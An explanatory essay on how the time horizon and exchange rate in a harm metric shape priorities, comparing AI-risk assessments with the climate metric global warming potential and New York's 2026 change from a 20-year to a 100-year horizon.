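# How the time horizon built into harm metrics changes AI risk prioritization

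## Harm metrics, exchange rates and time horizons

A harm metric is a rule that turns different harms into one number so that people can compare them or add them up. Any such rule needs an exchange rate, which fixes how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. It also needs a way to handle time, and the simplest is a time horizon, which sets the period the metric covers and gives no weight to harm after it. Climate policy has used an explicit metric of this kind since the 1990s. Global warming potential (GWP) converts a tonne of methane or another greenhouse gas into an amount of carbon dioxide, and that amount depends heavily on whether one adds up the warming over 20 years or 100. People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have no agreed metric, but their assessments still contain horizons and exchange rates.

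In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, some 1,100 leaders and experts scored 33 global risks for severity over the next two years and over the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, although the two questions differed only in the period. A ministry that funded work only on the top ten risks would fund AI safety if it used the ten-year list, but not if it used the two-year list.

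The time horizon may not explain the whole gap. The World Economic Forum suggests that the two-year rank may be low because respondents see AI harms as still relatively distant, or because they count them under more current risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The second explanation would account for the gap only if respondents stopped counting AI harms under other risks when thinking ten years ahead, which is possible.

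Nobody can rank a wrongly refused loan, a forged election video and a death in an epidemic without a common measure. In *A unifying framework for metrics for aggregating the climate effect of different emissions*, Tol and colleagues (2012) compare the same problem for greenhouse gases to adding apples and oranges. A haulier adds them by weight, a nutritionist by nutrient content and a grocer by price, and each measure suits its purpose. An average of the three would be useless to all of them. They note that their framework is general enough for impacts beyond climate change. If they are right, the best harm metric for AI depends on what it is used for, and an insurer pricing claims and a health ministry preparing for epidemics should expect to use different ones.

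Exchange rates between kinds of harm are easy to miss. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a case in which AI helps lone attackers make pathogens and plan their release. The yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report converts this increase into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies a value of roughly $8 million per death. Halving that value would make every harm measured in money count for more relative to harms measured in deaths. The World Economic Forum left this conversion to its respondents, who each privately weighed effects on populations, economies and the environment and then picked a number from 1 to 7.

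### Adding up harm over time

The treatment of time has a standard form. Let h(t) be the harm in year t, and w(t) the weight of that year. Then:

total harm = Σ h(t) × w(t), summed over all years t

The formula multiplies the harm in each year by how much that year counts, then adds up the results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a version for greenhouse gases in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), where the harm in each year is the impact with the extra emission minus the impact on a baseline path without it. Likewise, h(t) for AI should include only the epidemics that AI adds, because others would happen anyway.

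A time horizon of H years gives harm a weight of 1 up to year H and 0 afterwards, as in GWP. A discount rate of r per year gives harm in year t a weight of w(t) = 1/(1 + r)^t, which shrinks smoothly and never reaches zero. The table compares the two.

| Harm falls in | 10-year horizon | 100-year horizon | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Year 12 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Year 60 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
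| Year 150 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Tol and colleagues describe a finite horizon as an infinite discount rate that applies in the final year. Many specialists go further and treat choosing a horizon and choosing a discount rate as the same decision. Lueddeckens, Saling and Guenther (2020), in *Temporal issues in life cycle assessment*, found this view in much of the literature they reviewed on life cycle assessment, the method for adding up a product's environmental damage from raw material to disposal.

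The equivalence is exact for harms that continue at a constant rate forever, but it can be poor for harms that occur late. A 2% discount rate and a 50-year horizon both count 50 years' worth of a constant harm. If the whole harm instead falls in year 60, the 50-year horizon counts none of it, while the discount rate counts 30%.

Weighting every year equally, for ever, does not avoid the choice either. Under that weighting, any harm that never ends adds up to infinity, so a small permanent nuisance and a large permanent injustice count as equal. The IPCC acknowledges that both the weighting over time and the choice of which impact to measure involve value judgements.

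### When the event starts and when the damage falls

A ten-year time horizon can mean two things, and the difference matters most for disasters. The event window is the period in which a harmful event must begin in order to count. The consequence window is the period over which the assessor adds up that event's effects.

Suppose a pandemic starts in year 8 and is still killing people in year 12. An assessor who uses a single ten-year cut-off will count the deaths in years 8 to 10 and exclude the rest. One who includes any event that starts within ten years, and counts its harm for ten years from its start, will also count the deaths in year 12. If the pandemic started in year 11 instead, neither assessor would count any of its deaths.

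Forecasters often state only the event window. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked experts for the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. A one-year window is narrow for a slow disaster. An epidemic that broke out in November 2028 could cause most of its deaths in 2029, so whether it counts depends on how one dates the deaths.

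People who do life cycle assessment ran into this problem earlier. They use one horizon for the period in which a product causes emissions and another for the period over which they add up the warming. Lueddeckens and colleagues describe an assessor who sets out to cover 100 years and applies the 100-year GWP to each emission as it occurs. The assessment then counts the warming from an emission in year 99 until year 199. Some of the researchers they review call this an inconsistency, while others disagree and accept the differing horizons. The second position seems better for pandemics, since a rule that counts less of a disaster merely because it began late in the window is a poor measure of how bad the disaster would be.

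A time horizon can also be set by a fixed length or a fixed end date. A forecast of risk "by 2100" covers 74 years if made in 2026 and 50 years if made in 2050, so the total risk falls even if the yearly risk has not changed.

Hard cut-offs also reward delay. If an assessment ends in a given year, a company that stores carbon until the year after can claim the same credit as one that never emits it. The same can happen with AI risk even if no one is trying to game the metric. Under a ten-year horizon, a safeguard that postpones a harm from year 9 to year 11 counts as having prevented it.

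### Ongoing, accumulating and sudden harms

How much a horizon matters depends on the shape of h(t), and AI harms come in at least three shapes.

Ongoing harms occur at a roughly steady rate, so doubling the time horizon roughly doubles the total harm counted. The usual example is algorithmic bias, such as a hiring or lending system that wrongly turns down the same number of people each year.

Accumulating harms grow year by year. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the most developed account of them. Its "accumulative hypothesis" is that many smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken the systems a society relies on, such as democratic institutions, markets and networks of trust, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which the society cannot recover. Even without a collapse, the horizon matters because the harm grows each year. A harm of 1 unit in the first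 year, 2 in the second and so on totals 55 units over ten years and 210 over twenty, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the total.

Sudden harms are single large events with some yearly probability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the fuller account of the epidemic study, the median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if large language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the higher figure held every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% over two years and 14% over ten.

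To put a sudden harm into the formula, an assessor multiplies its probability by its size. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* arrives at 12,000 deaths a year this way. On the report's own figures, the epidemic behind that average would kill about 1.4 million people, and most years would have no such epidemic. Once averaged, a sudden harm with a constant yearly probability behaves just like an ongoing one. People who care especially about avoiding the worst case will think the average leaves out what matters to them.

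Accumulating harms create another problem for the formula, which adds up each year's harm as if it were separate. On Kasirzadeh's account, the harms interact, so the damage from one more disruption depends on how many came before. A yearly tally would show modest numbers right up to the collapse. For the same reason, Kasirzadeh rejects the common picture of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) as always a single decisive event.

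The decisions that matter may also come long before the harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 remark that slow declines of this sort may take a relatively long time to play out but still matter for policy now, because near-term choices may determine whether we end up on that track. A metric with a short horizon would include the period when those choices are made but miss the harm that follows.

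### Four things inside "near-term" and "long-term"

Much of the argument over AI priorities runs on a simpler vocabulary, in which some people work on "near-term" AI and others on "long-term" AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels mix four separate questions:

- Capabilities: does the harm come from the AI systems we have, or from much more advanced ones?
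- Impacts: does the harm fall soon, or far in the future? This is the question of timing.
- Certainty: how well do we understand the harm, and how speculative is it?
- Extremity: should we look at harms of every size, or put the very large ones first?

Each is a matter of degree, and writers switch between them, sometimes within one definition. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone point to a guide that defines near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced.

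This confusion has produced arguments in which the two sides address different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom, Etzioni's main target, had never assumed that it was imminent. Etzioni's evidence about timing did not address Bostrom's case, which rested on the size of the stakes.

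The two labels also leave out some kinds of problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from algorithms already in use could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. If so, the problem would involve current capabilities but long-term impacts. The epidemic forecast for 2028 also fits neither label, because it is close in time, extreme in size and highly uncertain, and it assumes AI abilities well short of superintelligence.

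The formula for total harm covers three of the four questions. Timing enters through the weight w(t), and extremity through the size of h(t). Certainty enters only partly, as a probability, because a well-measured 1% and a guess of 1% produce the same total. Capability has no term of its own and affects the total only through when the harm begins and how large it is.

The divide has persisted despite the criticism. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of AI ethics research, which deals mostly with the social effects of AI in use, and AI safety research, which deals with failures and loss of control. Bias, fairness, working conditions and the environment are prominent in the ethics papers, while words for catastrophic risk appear only in the safety papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the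 "distraction argument" that contributes to the dispute, which is the complaint that attention to improbable existential risks takes talent and money away from harms that marginalised communities already suffer.

That complaint is partly about time, and changing the horizon affects only that part. A critic who finds the evidence for AI catastrophe too thin will think so at any horizon. Someone who believes we should help the worst-off first has a reason to favour present injustices whatever weight year ten receives, and would have to argue for that priority through the exchange rate.

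## How global warming potential turns different gases into one number

A tonne of methane initially traps about 118 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide, but chemical reactions in the air soon break it down. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021), gives methane a lifetime of 11.8 years. About 37% of the tonne therefore remains after 11.8 years, 18% after 20, and almost nothing after a century.

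Carbon dioxide is a weak greenhouse gas per tonne, but it is persistent. It moves into plants, soils and the oceans rather than breaking down, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. About 41% of a tonne is still in the air after 100 years and 28% after 500. It is weak partly because the air already contains so much of it. *Radiative Forcing of Climate*, a chapter by Shine, Derwent and colleagues in the IPCC's first assessment in 1990, explains that the air is already opaque at the wavelengths carbon dioxide absorbs best, so an extra tonne has an effect mainly at the edges of that band.

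GWP compares the two gases by adding up the radiative forcing of each, which is the change it causes in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. For a gas x and a time horizon of H years:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ aₓ Cₓ(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ a_CO₂ C_CO₂(t) dt

Here a is the forcing from one tonne of the gas while it is in the air, and C(t) is the fraction of that tonne still there after t years. The numerator adds up the forcing from one tonne of the gas between year 0 and year H, and the denominator does the same for carbon dioxide, so carbon dioxide always scores exactly 1. Scientists measure or model a and C, but someone has to choose H.

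### Methane at 20, 100 and 500 years

The calculation needs the relative strength of the two gases and the rate at which each disappears.

The IPCC estimates that one extra part per billion of methane adds 0.00057 watts per square metre, compared with 0.0000133 for carbon dioxide, which makes methane about 43 times as strong. Nearly a third of methane's figure comes from the extra ozone and high-altitude water vapour it leads to. Methane molecules are also lighter, so a tonne of methane contains about 2.75 times as many molecules as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Multiplying 43 by 2.75 gives the factor of 118.

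Methane's decay is a simple exponential, C(t) = e^(−t/11.8). Carbon dioxide needs four terms, because different parts of the carbon cycle absorb it at different speeds. The IPCC uses a function from the multi-model analysis by Joos, Roth and Fuglestvedt, in *CO2 pulse response function for the calculation of Global Warming Potentials*:

C(t) = 0.217 + 0.224 e^(−t/394) + 0.282 e^(−t/36.5) + 0.276 e^(−t/4.3)

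Roughly 28% of the tonne of CO2 leaves the atmosphere with a lifetime of about 4 years, another 28% with a lifetime of 37 years, and 22% with a lifetime of 394 years. In this function, the remaining 22% never leaves.

The integral of C(t) is easiest to read as the number of years the whole tonne would have to stay in the air to produce the same total. For methane, this is 11.8 × (1 − e^(−H/11.8)), which at a 20-year horizon is 11.8 × 0.816, or 9.6 years. For carbon dioxide, the four terms contribute 4.35, 4.37, 4.35 and 1.18, which add up to 14.2 years. Methane's GWP20 is therefore 118 × 9.6 ÷ 14.2, or about 80. The calculation is the same for the other two horizons.

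| Horizon | Methane, full-strength years | Carbon dioxide, full-strength years | Methane's GWP by this calculation | IPCC's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 9.6 | 14.2 | 80 | 81.2 |
| 100 years | 11.8 | 52.4 | 27 | 27.9 |
| 500 years | 11.8 | 183.6 | 7.6 | 7.95 |

The IPCC's values are slightly higher because they include the carbon dioxide that land and oceans release when methane warms the surface.

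Methane's total levels off at 11.8 years because almost none of the gas is left after 100 years. Carbon dioxide's total keeps growing because 22% of the gas stays in the air permanently, which adds more than a fifth of a full-strength year every year. A longer horizon therefore increases the denominator, carbon dioxide's total, much more than the numerator, methane's total. This is why methane's GWP falls from 80 over 20 years to 27 over 100 years and 7.6 over 500 years.

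Methane's published global warming potential depends on where the gas came from. Methane breaks down mostly into carbon dioxide, and if it came from a gas well or a coal mine, that carbon is new to the atmosphere. The IPCC therefore gives fossil methane higher values of 82.5 over 20 years, 29.8 over 100 years and 10.0 over 500 years. Methane from cattle or rice fields contains carbon that plants had recently taken out of the air, and its 100-year value is 27.0. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* explains how to choose among these figures, which the IPCC spread over three sections of two working groups' reports.

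Scientists have also revised the inputs, including methane's lifetime, which Shine and colleagues put at 10 years, and the model of how carbon dioxide leaves the air. The table compares the IPCC's early values for methane with the current ones.

| IPCC assessment | GWP20 | GWP100 | GWP500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 63 | 21 | 9 |
| 1995 | 56 | 21 | 6.5 |
| 2021 | 81.2 | 27.9 | 7.95 |

Three decades of research raised methane's 100-year global warming potential by a third. Switching from a 100-year to a 20-year horizon roughly triples the value, and would have done so at any time in those three decades.

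Methane is an extreme case among the major gases, and the horizon affects others differently. Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertiliser, has a lifetime of 109 years and a GWP of 273 at both 20 and 100 years. For gases that outlast most of the carbon dioxide, GWP rises with the horizon. PFC-14, an industrial gas with a lifetime of 50,000 years, has a GWP of about 5,300 at 20 years and 7,400 at 100. The GWP of HCFC-22, a refrigerant that lasts about 12 years, falls from 5,690 to 1,960 between the same two horizons. HCFC-22 therefore ranks slightly above PFC-14 at 20 years and far below it at 100.

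### Two projects and the horizon at which they tie

Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. One would prevent the release of 1 million tonnes of methane, and the other would prevent the release of 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The methane project is worth 81.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent with GWP20, but 27.9 million tonnes with GWP100. The methane project therefore ranks higher with GWP20, and the carbon dioxide project ranks higher with GWP100.

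The two tie at the horizon where methane's GWP equals 50, which means 118 × methane's full-strength years = 50 × carbon dioxide's full-strength years. This equation has no simple algebraic solution, but trial and error gives a horizon of about 44 years. At that point methane has 11.5 full-strength years, carbon dioxide has 27.3, and both sides come to roughly 1,360. Including the carbon cycle effect would move the tie a year or two later.

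From about year 16, the carbon dioxide project prevents more forcing each year than the methane project does. But by then the methane project has prevented so much more in total that the carbon dioxide project needs almost three more decades to catch up. The ranking at 44 years therefore depends heavily on the forcing prevented in the first 15.

The choice of horizon matters here only because the projects are similar in size. If the carbon dioxide project prevented 100 million tonnes, it would win at any horizon longer than about 10 years. If it prevented 20 million tonnes, the methane project would win at any horizon shorter than about 145 years. Before debating horizons, it helps to calculate the one at which the projects tie, because if it lies outside the range anyone would defend, the debate doesn't affect the decision.

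The choice of horizon affects this ranking more than scientific uncertainty does. The IPCC gives fossil methane a very likely range of 82.5 ± 25.8 at 20 years and 29.8 ± 11 at 100 years. The lowest value in the first range, about 57, is above 50, and the highest in the second, about 41, is below it, so the methane project wins at 20 years and loses at 100 throughout both ranges. Better measurements of methane would not settle the choice between these two projects, because the government would still have to decide how far ahead to look.

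### What the number leaves out

GWP leaves out all forcing after year H, which is a larger share of the total for long-lived gases. A 100-year horizon captures practically all of methane's direct forcing, but more than 70% of the forcing that carbon dioxide causes over 500 years comes after year 100. A 20-year horizon misses about 18% of methane's direct total and 92% of carbon dioxide's 500-year total. Any finite horizon therefore understates the long-lived gas relative to the short-lived one, and a shorter horizon understates it more.

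The IPCC describes a chain of causes that runs from emissions to forcing, then to temperature, then to damage. Each step brings a metric closer to what people care about but adds uncertainty, because it needs another model. GWP stops at forcing, so it measures the energy a gas traps rather than the warming that results. Much of the energy that methane traps in its first decades has escaped back to space by the end of a century. Measured by its effect on temperature in year 100, a tonne of methane is equivalent to only 5.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 27.9 under GWP100.

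Equal totals in carbon dioxide equivalent can therefore lead to different temperatures. Cuts made largely in methane reduce warming sooner, but the same total cut in carbon dioxide alone leaves the planet cooler at the end of the century. The IPCC cites an estimate that, on emission paths with an even chance of limiting warming to 2°C, the temperature could vary by as much as 0.17°C for the same GWP100 total, depending on the mix of gases. That is about a fifth of the warming still to come on those paths.

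The third omission is continuing emissions. GWP describes a single release, but most real sources keep emitting. If a herd of cattle emits one tonne of methane a year, its methane builds up in the air for only a few decades, until it reaches about 11.8 tonnes. After that, each year's new tonne only replaces what has broken down, and the forcing levels off. GWP100 treats a power station that emits 27.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year as equal to the herd, but the station's carbon dioxide keeps building up for as long as it runs, because part of each year's emission stays in the air.

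The IPCC's GWP values also give the relative forcing of these two sources, because the forcing from a steady source in year H equals the total forcing from a single release over H years. The herd causes about 2.9 times as much forcing as the power station after 20 years, the same amount after 100 years, and less than 30% as much after 500 years. In the terms used earlier for AI harms, the herd soon becomes an ongoing harm and the power station is an accumulating one, so a single exchange rate makes their forcing equal in only one year.

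According to the IPCC, GWP100 overstates the temperature effect of constant methane emissions, such as those from a country's large, stable herds, by a factor of 3 to 4 over 20 years. It understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of 4 to 5 over the 20 years after the source starts. If a country halves its methane emissions and holds them there, its warming from methane could decline while its running total of carbon dioxide equivalent keeps rising. Newer methods such as GWP* address this by weighting changes in the emission rate separately.

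None of this makes GWP wrong as a measure of a gas's radiative forcing over a chosen period, relative to carbon dioxide. The IPCC acknowledged in 2007 that equal GWP totals do not produce the same warming over time, but still judged that a policy using GWP to cover several gases was very likely better than one covering only carbon dioxide. That seems right, because a poor exchange rate between methane and carbon dioxide can lead people to fund a less effective project, but a policy covering only carbon dioxide gives them no reason to cut methane.

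### Four assumptions between GWP and a full measure of damage

GWP began as a physical index, but economists can derive it from a theory of what policy ought to do. Tol and colleagues start with a decision maker who wants to keep the combined cost of climate damage and of cutting emissions as low as possible. For each gas, the best policy is to cut emissions until the cost of avoiding one more tonne equals the damage that tonne would cause over all future years, discounted to the present. The right exchange rate between two gases is then the ratio of those damages. Economists call it the global damage potential:

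global damage potential = damage from one more tonne of the gas, over all future years and discounted ÷ the same for carbon dioxide

This is the full measure of which GWP is a simplified version. Tol and colleagues show that the two are identical under four assumptions:

1. There is a finite time horizon.
2. The discount rate is zero.
3. The concentrations of gases in the atmosphere stay constant.
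4. Damage is proportional to radiative forcing.

The first two assumptions, a fixed time horizon and a zero discount rate, together give every year a weight of 1 up to the horizon and 0 after it. They have opposite effects on methane's value. Removing the horizon while keeping a zero discount rate would lower that value by counting centuries more of carbon dioxide's forcing. Adding a positive discount rate would raise it by giving later years less weight. How far the two errors cancel depends on the discount rate.

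The third assumption is known to be false. The effect of an extra tonne depends on what is already in the air. Because the best absorption wavelengths are nearly saturated, each further tonne of carbon dioxide adds less forcing, so in a future with more carbon dioxide, today's carbon dioxide emissions would cause less forcing than GWP implies. Methane's lifetime can also change. Shine and colleagues noted in 1990 that some emission scenarios lengthened it by as much as half. Both changes would raise methane's value relative to carbon dioxide, by an amount that depends on future emissions.

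The fourth assumption is probably the most consequential. It treats damage as proportional to forcing, so an extra watt per square metre does the same harm in a cool world as in a hot one. Most people who worry about climate change instead expect the step from 3°C to 4°C of warming to do far more harm than the step from 1°C to 2°C. If they are right and the planet keeps warming, the same forcing does more harm in 2100 than in 2030, and carbon dioxide should count for more than it does under GWP100. If the planet warms for a few decades and then cools, the years around the peak matter most, and how much methane should count depends on how close the peak is.

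Replacing these assumptions with better ones would require estimating climate damage far into the future and agreeing on a discount rate. Tol and colleagues regard the more realistic assumptions as uncertain and even controversial, and they accept that GWP is arguably a simple and transparent version of the full measure. The time horizon H is usually part of the name, as in "GWP100", but the assumption about damage is much easier to overlook because readers have to look at the formula to find it.

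## How the 100-year horizon became standard and what it did to climate policy

Most people who use GWP100 did not choose its 100-year horizon. In 1990, Shine and colleagues calculated warming potentials over 20, 100 and 500 years and presented all three as "candidates for discussion" with no special significance. They gave only loose guidance on which to use, suggesting that a horizon of 100 years or more might suit studies of sea-level rise, while a few decades might suit studies of short-term effects, because models showed the continents responding quickly to extra forcing.

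Shine and colleagues were just as tentative about the metric itself. The idea followed ozone depletion potential, an index that governments already used in the Montreal Protocol to control chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They offered a simple version for greenhouse gases partly to illustrate how difficult the concept was, and they warned that perhaps no single approach would meet all of policymakers' needs.

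Their estimates of human emissions in 1990 show how much depended on the horizon. People released about 26,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 300 million tonnes of methane that year. The table converts the methane to carbon dioxide equivalents using the 1990 values.

| Horizon | One tonne of methane counts as | All methane, in million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Relative to carbon dioxide emissions |
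|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 63 tonnes | 18,900 | 73% |
| 100 years | 21 tonnes | 6,300 | 24% |
| 500 years | 9 tonnes | 2,700 | 10% |

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited emissions from industrialised countries, made one of the candidate horizons, 100 years, the rule. The treaty covered carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and several fluorinated gases together and let governments choose which to cut, so it needed an exchange rate between them. Negotiators adopted the 100-year values from the IPCC's 1995 assessment.

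Keith Shine, a meteorologist who led the 1990 chapter, told climate negotiators in a later talk, *Historical Overview and Background*, that he was partly "to blame" for the metric. He wondered whether they had simply taken the middle value of the three. Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, also suspect that the middle position helped, and they found few attempts to justify the choice. One came from the World Meteorological Organization, which judged in an early assessment that the 100-year values gave a "balanced representation" of the various time horizons for climate response. This reasoning is close to recommending the middle value because it is in the middle. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC concluded that no scientific argument favoured 100 years over other choices.

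Shine concluded that the use of GWP100 is arguably an "accident of birth". Negotiators used GWP because it was the only metric the IPCC had assessed at the time of Kyoto. That does not explain why they chose 100 years, since the IPCC had assessed the other two horizons just as thoroughly.

### Why 100 years stayed

GWP became more useful with each IPCC assessment because each gave values for more gases. Shine counted about 20 in the first, 40 in the second, 90 in the third and 100 in the fourth. The first three did not pursue any alternative. The fourth, in 2007, discussed a metric that measures temperature instead of forcing but gave no values for it, so a government that wanted to use it would have had to calculate its own. Shine suspected that a degree of "mutual satisfaction" between the IPCC and policymakers had discouraged both from looking for alternatives.

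After the 2007 assessment, experts told the UN climate convention that GWP was not designed with a particular policy goal in mind and that the best metric depended on the goal (reproduced in Fuglestvedt, Reisinger and Korecha, *Overview*, 2023). They asked for timely information about future goals so that they could work on alternatives. But the Kyoto Protocol set no specific climate target, such as a maximum temperature, and Shine pointed out that this made it hard to say whether GWP100 was suitable. A follow-up workshop ended with no specific conclusions or recommendations.

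Shine also warned that moving to another metric would have drawbacks. Some are easy to see, since governments have written their targets and past totals in GWP100, and a country that switches alone can no longer compare itself with its neighbours. This is a reason to keep any standard once it is common, even if every expert would have preferred a different horizon at the start.

The IPCC still uses GWP100 to add up emissions in its reports, but Fuglestvedt and colleagues show that it increasingly lists emissions gas by gas, with the combined total as a supplement. Readers who dislike the 100-year horizon can then apply another one. This seems the easiest remedy, because it keeps the shared standard and adds only a few columns to a table.

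### New York tries 20 years

New York State broke with the standard in 2019, when its Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act required the state to measure emissions with GWP20 and to cut them from their 1990 level by 40% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. According to Kinniburgh (2026), *Hochul Could Try to Change New York's Emissions Math Again*, Maryland is the only other US state to use the 20-year metric. The Methane Project at Cornell University (2026) counts two others, including California.

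Robert Howarth, a Cornell professor who advised the state on the law, has argued for GWP20 because it captures methane's strong early effect. Other analysts objected that it could favour quick fixes over long-term cuts. The dispute had large consequences because methane is the main component of natural gas, which heats many of the state's buildings.

In the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Emission Equivalence Metrics* (2026), Maggie DeLessio gives the example of an imaginary dairy farm that emits 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 150 tonnes of methane a year. With the law's GWP20 value of 84 for methane, the farm emits 15,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. With the matching GWP100 value of 28, it emits 7,200. New York typically requires facilities to report their emissions if they reach 10,000 tonnes, so the farmer has to report only under GWP20. The farm reaches the threshold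 when a tonne of methane counts as about 47 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which corresponds to a horizon of a little under 50 years by the calculation in the previous section.

By 2025 New York was well behind its targets. It had missed its deadline to issue the regulations that would enforce them, and in October a court ruled that the delay broke the law. Governor Kathy Hochul had tried to change the accounting in 2023 but dropped the idea within days after climate groups protested. In January 2026 the head of the state's energy research authority told legislators that New York would be much closer to its 2030 goal if it used the same method as its peers. Hochul proposed the change again in March, and it became law with the state budget on May 26.

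Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State's Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026) compares the state's figures under the old rules with those under the UN method, the closest existing match for the new rules.

| | Original New York rules | UN method |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2023, million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | 354.06 | 191.17 |
| Cut from 1990 to 2023 | 14.8% | 24% |

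The match is inexact because, for example, New York still counts emissions from generating the electricity it imports. But by these figures, the state's total fell by 46% with no reduction in fuel use.

The percentage cut changes too, even though the state recalculates 1990 in the same way. The overall cut is an average of the cuts in each gas, weighted by how much that gas contributed in 1990. If every gas had fallen by the same share, the exchange rate would make no difference. But New York had reduced carbon dioxide more than methane, largely by closing its coal-fired power stations, so a lower value for methane gives carbon dioxide more weight and makes the overall cut larger.

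The UN method also reduces the further cut needed by 2030. Under the old rules, the 2030 limit was 245.87 million tonnes, so the state had to cut its 2023 emissions by another 31%. Under the UN method, 2023 emissions were 191.17 million tonnes, 24% below the 1990 level. That implies a 1990 level of about 252 million tonnes and a 2030 limit of about 151 million, which would require a further cut of about 21%. Officials estimated that the 2030 target was within reach under the UN method but would not be met until at least 2037 under the old rules.

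Legislators loosened the goal along with the metric. *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm BCLP, describes the 2030 milestone as effectively gone. A 60% cut by 2040 replaces it, but regulators must pursue that cut only as far as it is feasible and cost-effective. The 85% cut by 2050 remains binding.

The gas industry expects the change to affect what gets built. In S&P Global's *NY climate law rollback boosts gas system amid reliability concerns* (2026), Nicholas Stalnecker of Williams Companies, which is building a gas pipeline to New York City, says utilities can now revisit their long-term plans and recalculate the cheapest way to supply their customers. A utility that had planned to use hydrogen, or to avoid a new pipeline, could use more shale gas instead. Stalnecker has an interest in that outcome, and the new deadlines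 and cost tests matter as well as the horizon. Still, a planner who compares options by cost per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent will rank a project that cuts methane lower when each tonne of methane counts for a third as much.

### How much of the drop came from the horizon

Governor Hochul told Albany's *Times Union* that New York would be "almost number one" in the country without the 20-year standard. Howarth (2026) calls this simply wrong in *Climate Disruption, Energy Affordability, and Greenhouse-Gas Accounting in New York*. Hochul also attributes effects to the 20-year horizon that come partly from other rules.

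The legislature made three changes to the accounting at once. It replaced GWP20 with GWP100. It stopped counting out-of-state emissions from extracting and transporting the fossil fuels New York imports, such as methane leaks at gas wells in Pennsylvania. And it separated out carbon dioxide from biological sources such as wood and landfill gas, apparently so that burning these fuels counts as zero emissions.

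By a rough calculation, the change of horizon cannot explain the whole drop of 163 million tonnes. Cutting methane's weight from 84 to 28 removes two-thirds of its contribution and leaves carbon dioxide's unchanged. To account for the whole drop, methane and other gases whose weights fell as much would have had to make up about 244 million of the original 354 million tonnes, or 69%, but methane's actual share was far smaller.

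The share of the drop that the horizon explains depends on whether the horizon or the treatment of imported fuel changes first. Suppose a state has 0.5 million tonnes of methane leaking inside its borders and 1 million tonnes leaking elsewhere from the fuel it buys. These leaks count as 126 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under the old rules (1.5 × 84) and 14 million under the new ones (0.5 × 28), a drop of 112 million. If the state changes the horizon first, that step removes 84 million tonnes, and excluding the imported fuel's leaks removes the other 28 million. If it excludes those leaks first, that step removes 84 million and changing the horizon removes 28 million. Either change can therefore account for three-quarters or one-quarter of the drop.

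The available evidence suggests that upstream emissions mattered more than the horizon. According to Columbia Law School, natural gas now looks cleaner partly because of the horizon, but even more because upstream emissions are excluded. RMI, a non-profit that promotes clean energy, reached a similar view in *Reality Check* by comparing pathways to the 2050 target. All of them cut measured emissions by 85%, but the pathway under New York's 20-year rules, which include upstream emissions, avoided 66% more warming than one under the older accounting. Most of the difference came from upstream emissions, and GWP20 added to it by making methane and some refrigerants more urgent. However, RMI took the older pathway from a 2020 study and the newer ones from the state's 2022 plan, so changes in other assumptions may have affected the comparison.

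As RMI points out, changing the metric doesn't change physical emissions, but it can change what a law allows if the law's limits depend on that metric. New York's law set its limits in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a change in the metric altered how much gas residents could burn while still complying.

The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University observed during the budget fight that both sides risked arguing over the effect on the state's scorecard instead of how to compare the damage from methane with that from carbon dioxide. That criticism seems fair, because a principled case for GWP100 would concern the value of preventing warming after 2046, and it would be just as strong if New York had been ahead of its target.

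### New Zealand's separate target for methane

New Zealand avoided choosing a horizon for its main targets. By contrast, a country with one net-zero target for all gases has to remove carbon dioxide to balance any methane it cannot eliminate. Each remaining tonne of methane requires about 28 tonnes of removal under GWP100 and 84 under GWP20. DeLessio explains that net zero under GWP100 would make global temperature peak and then fall, while net zero under GWP20 would require so much removal that it may be harder to reach in the same time.

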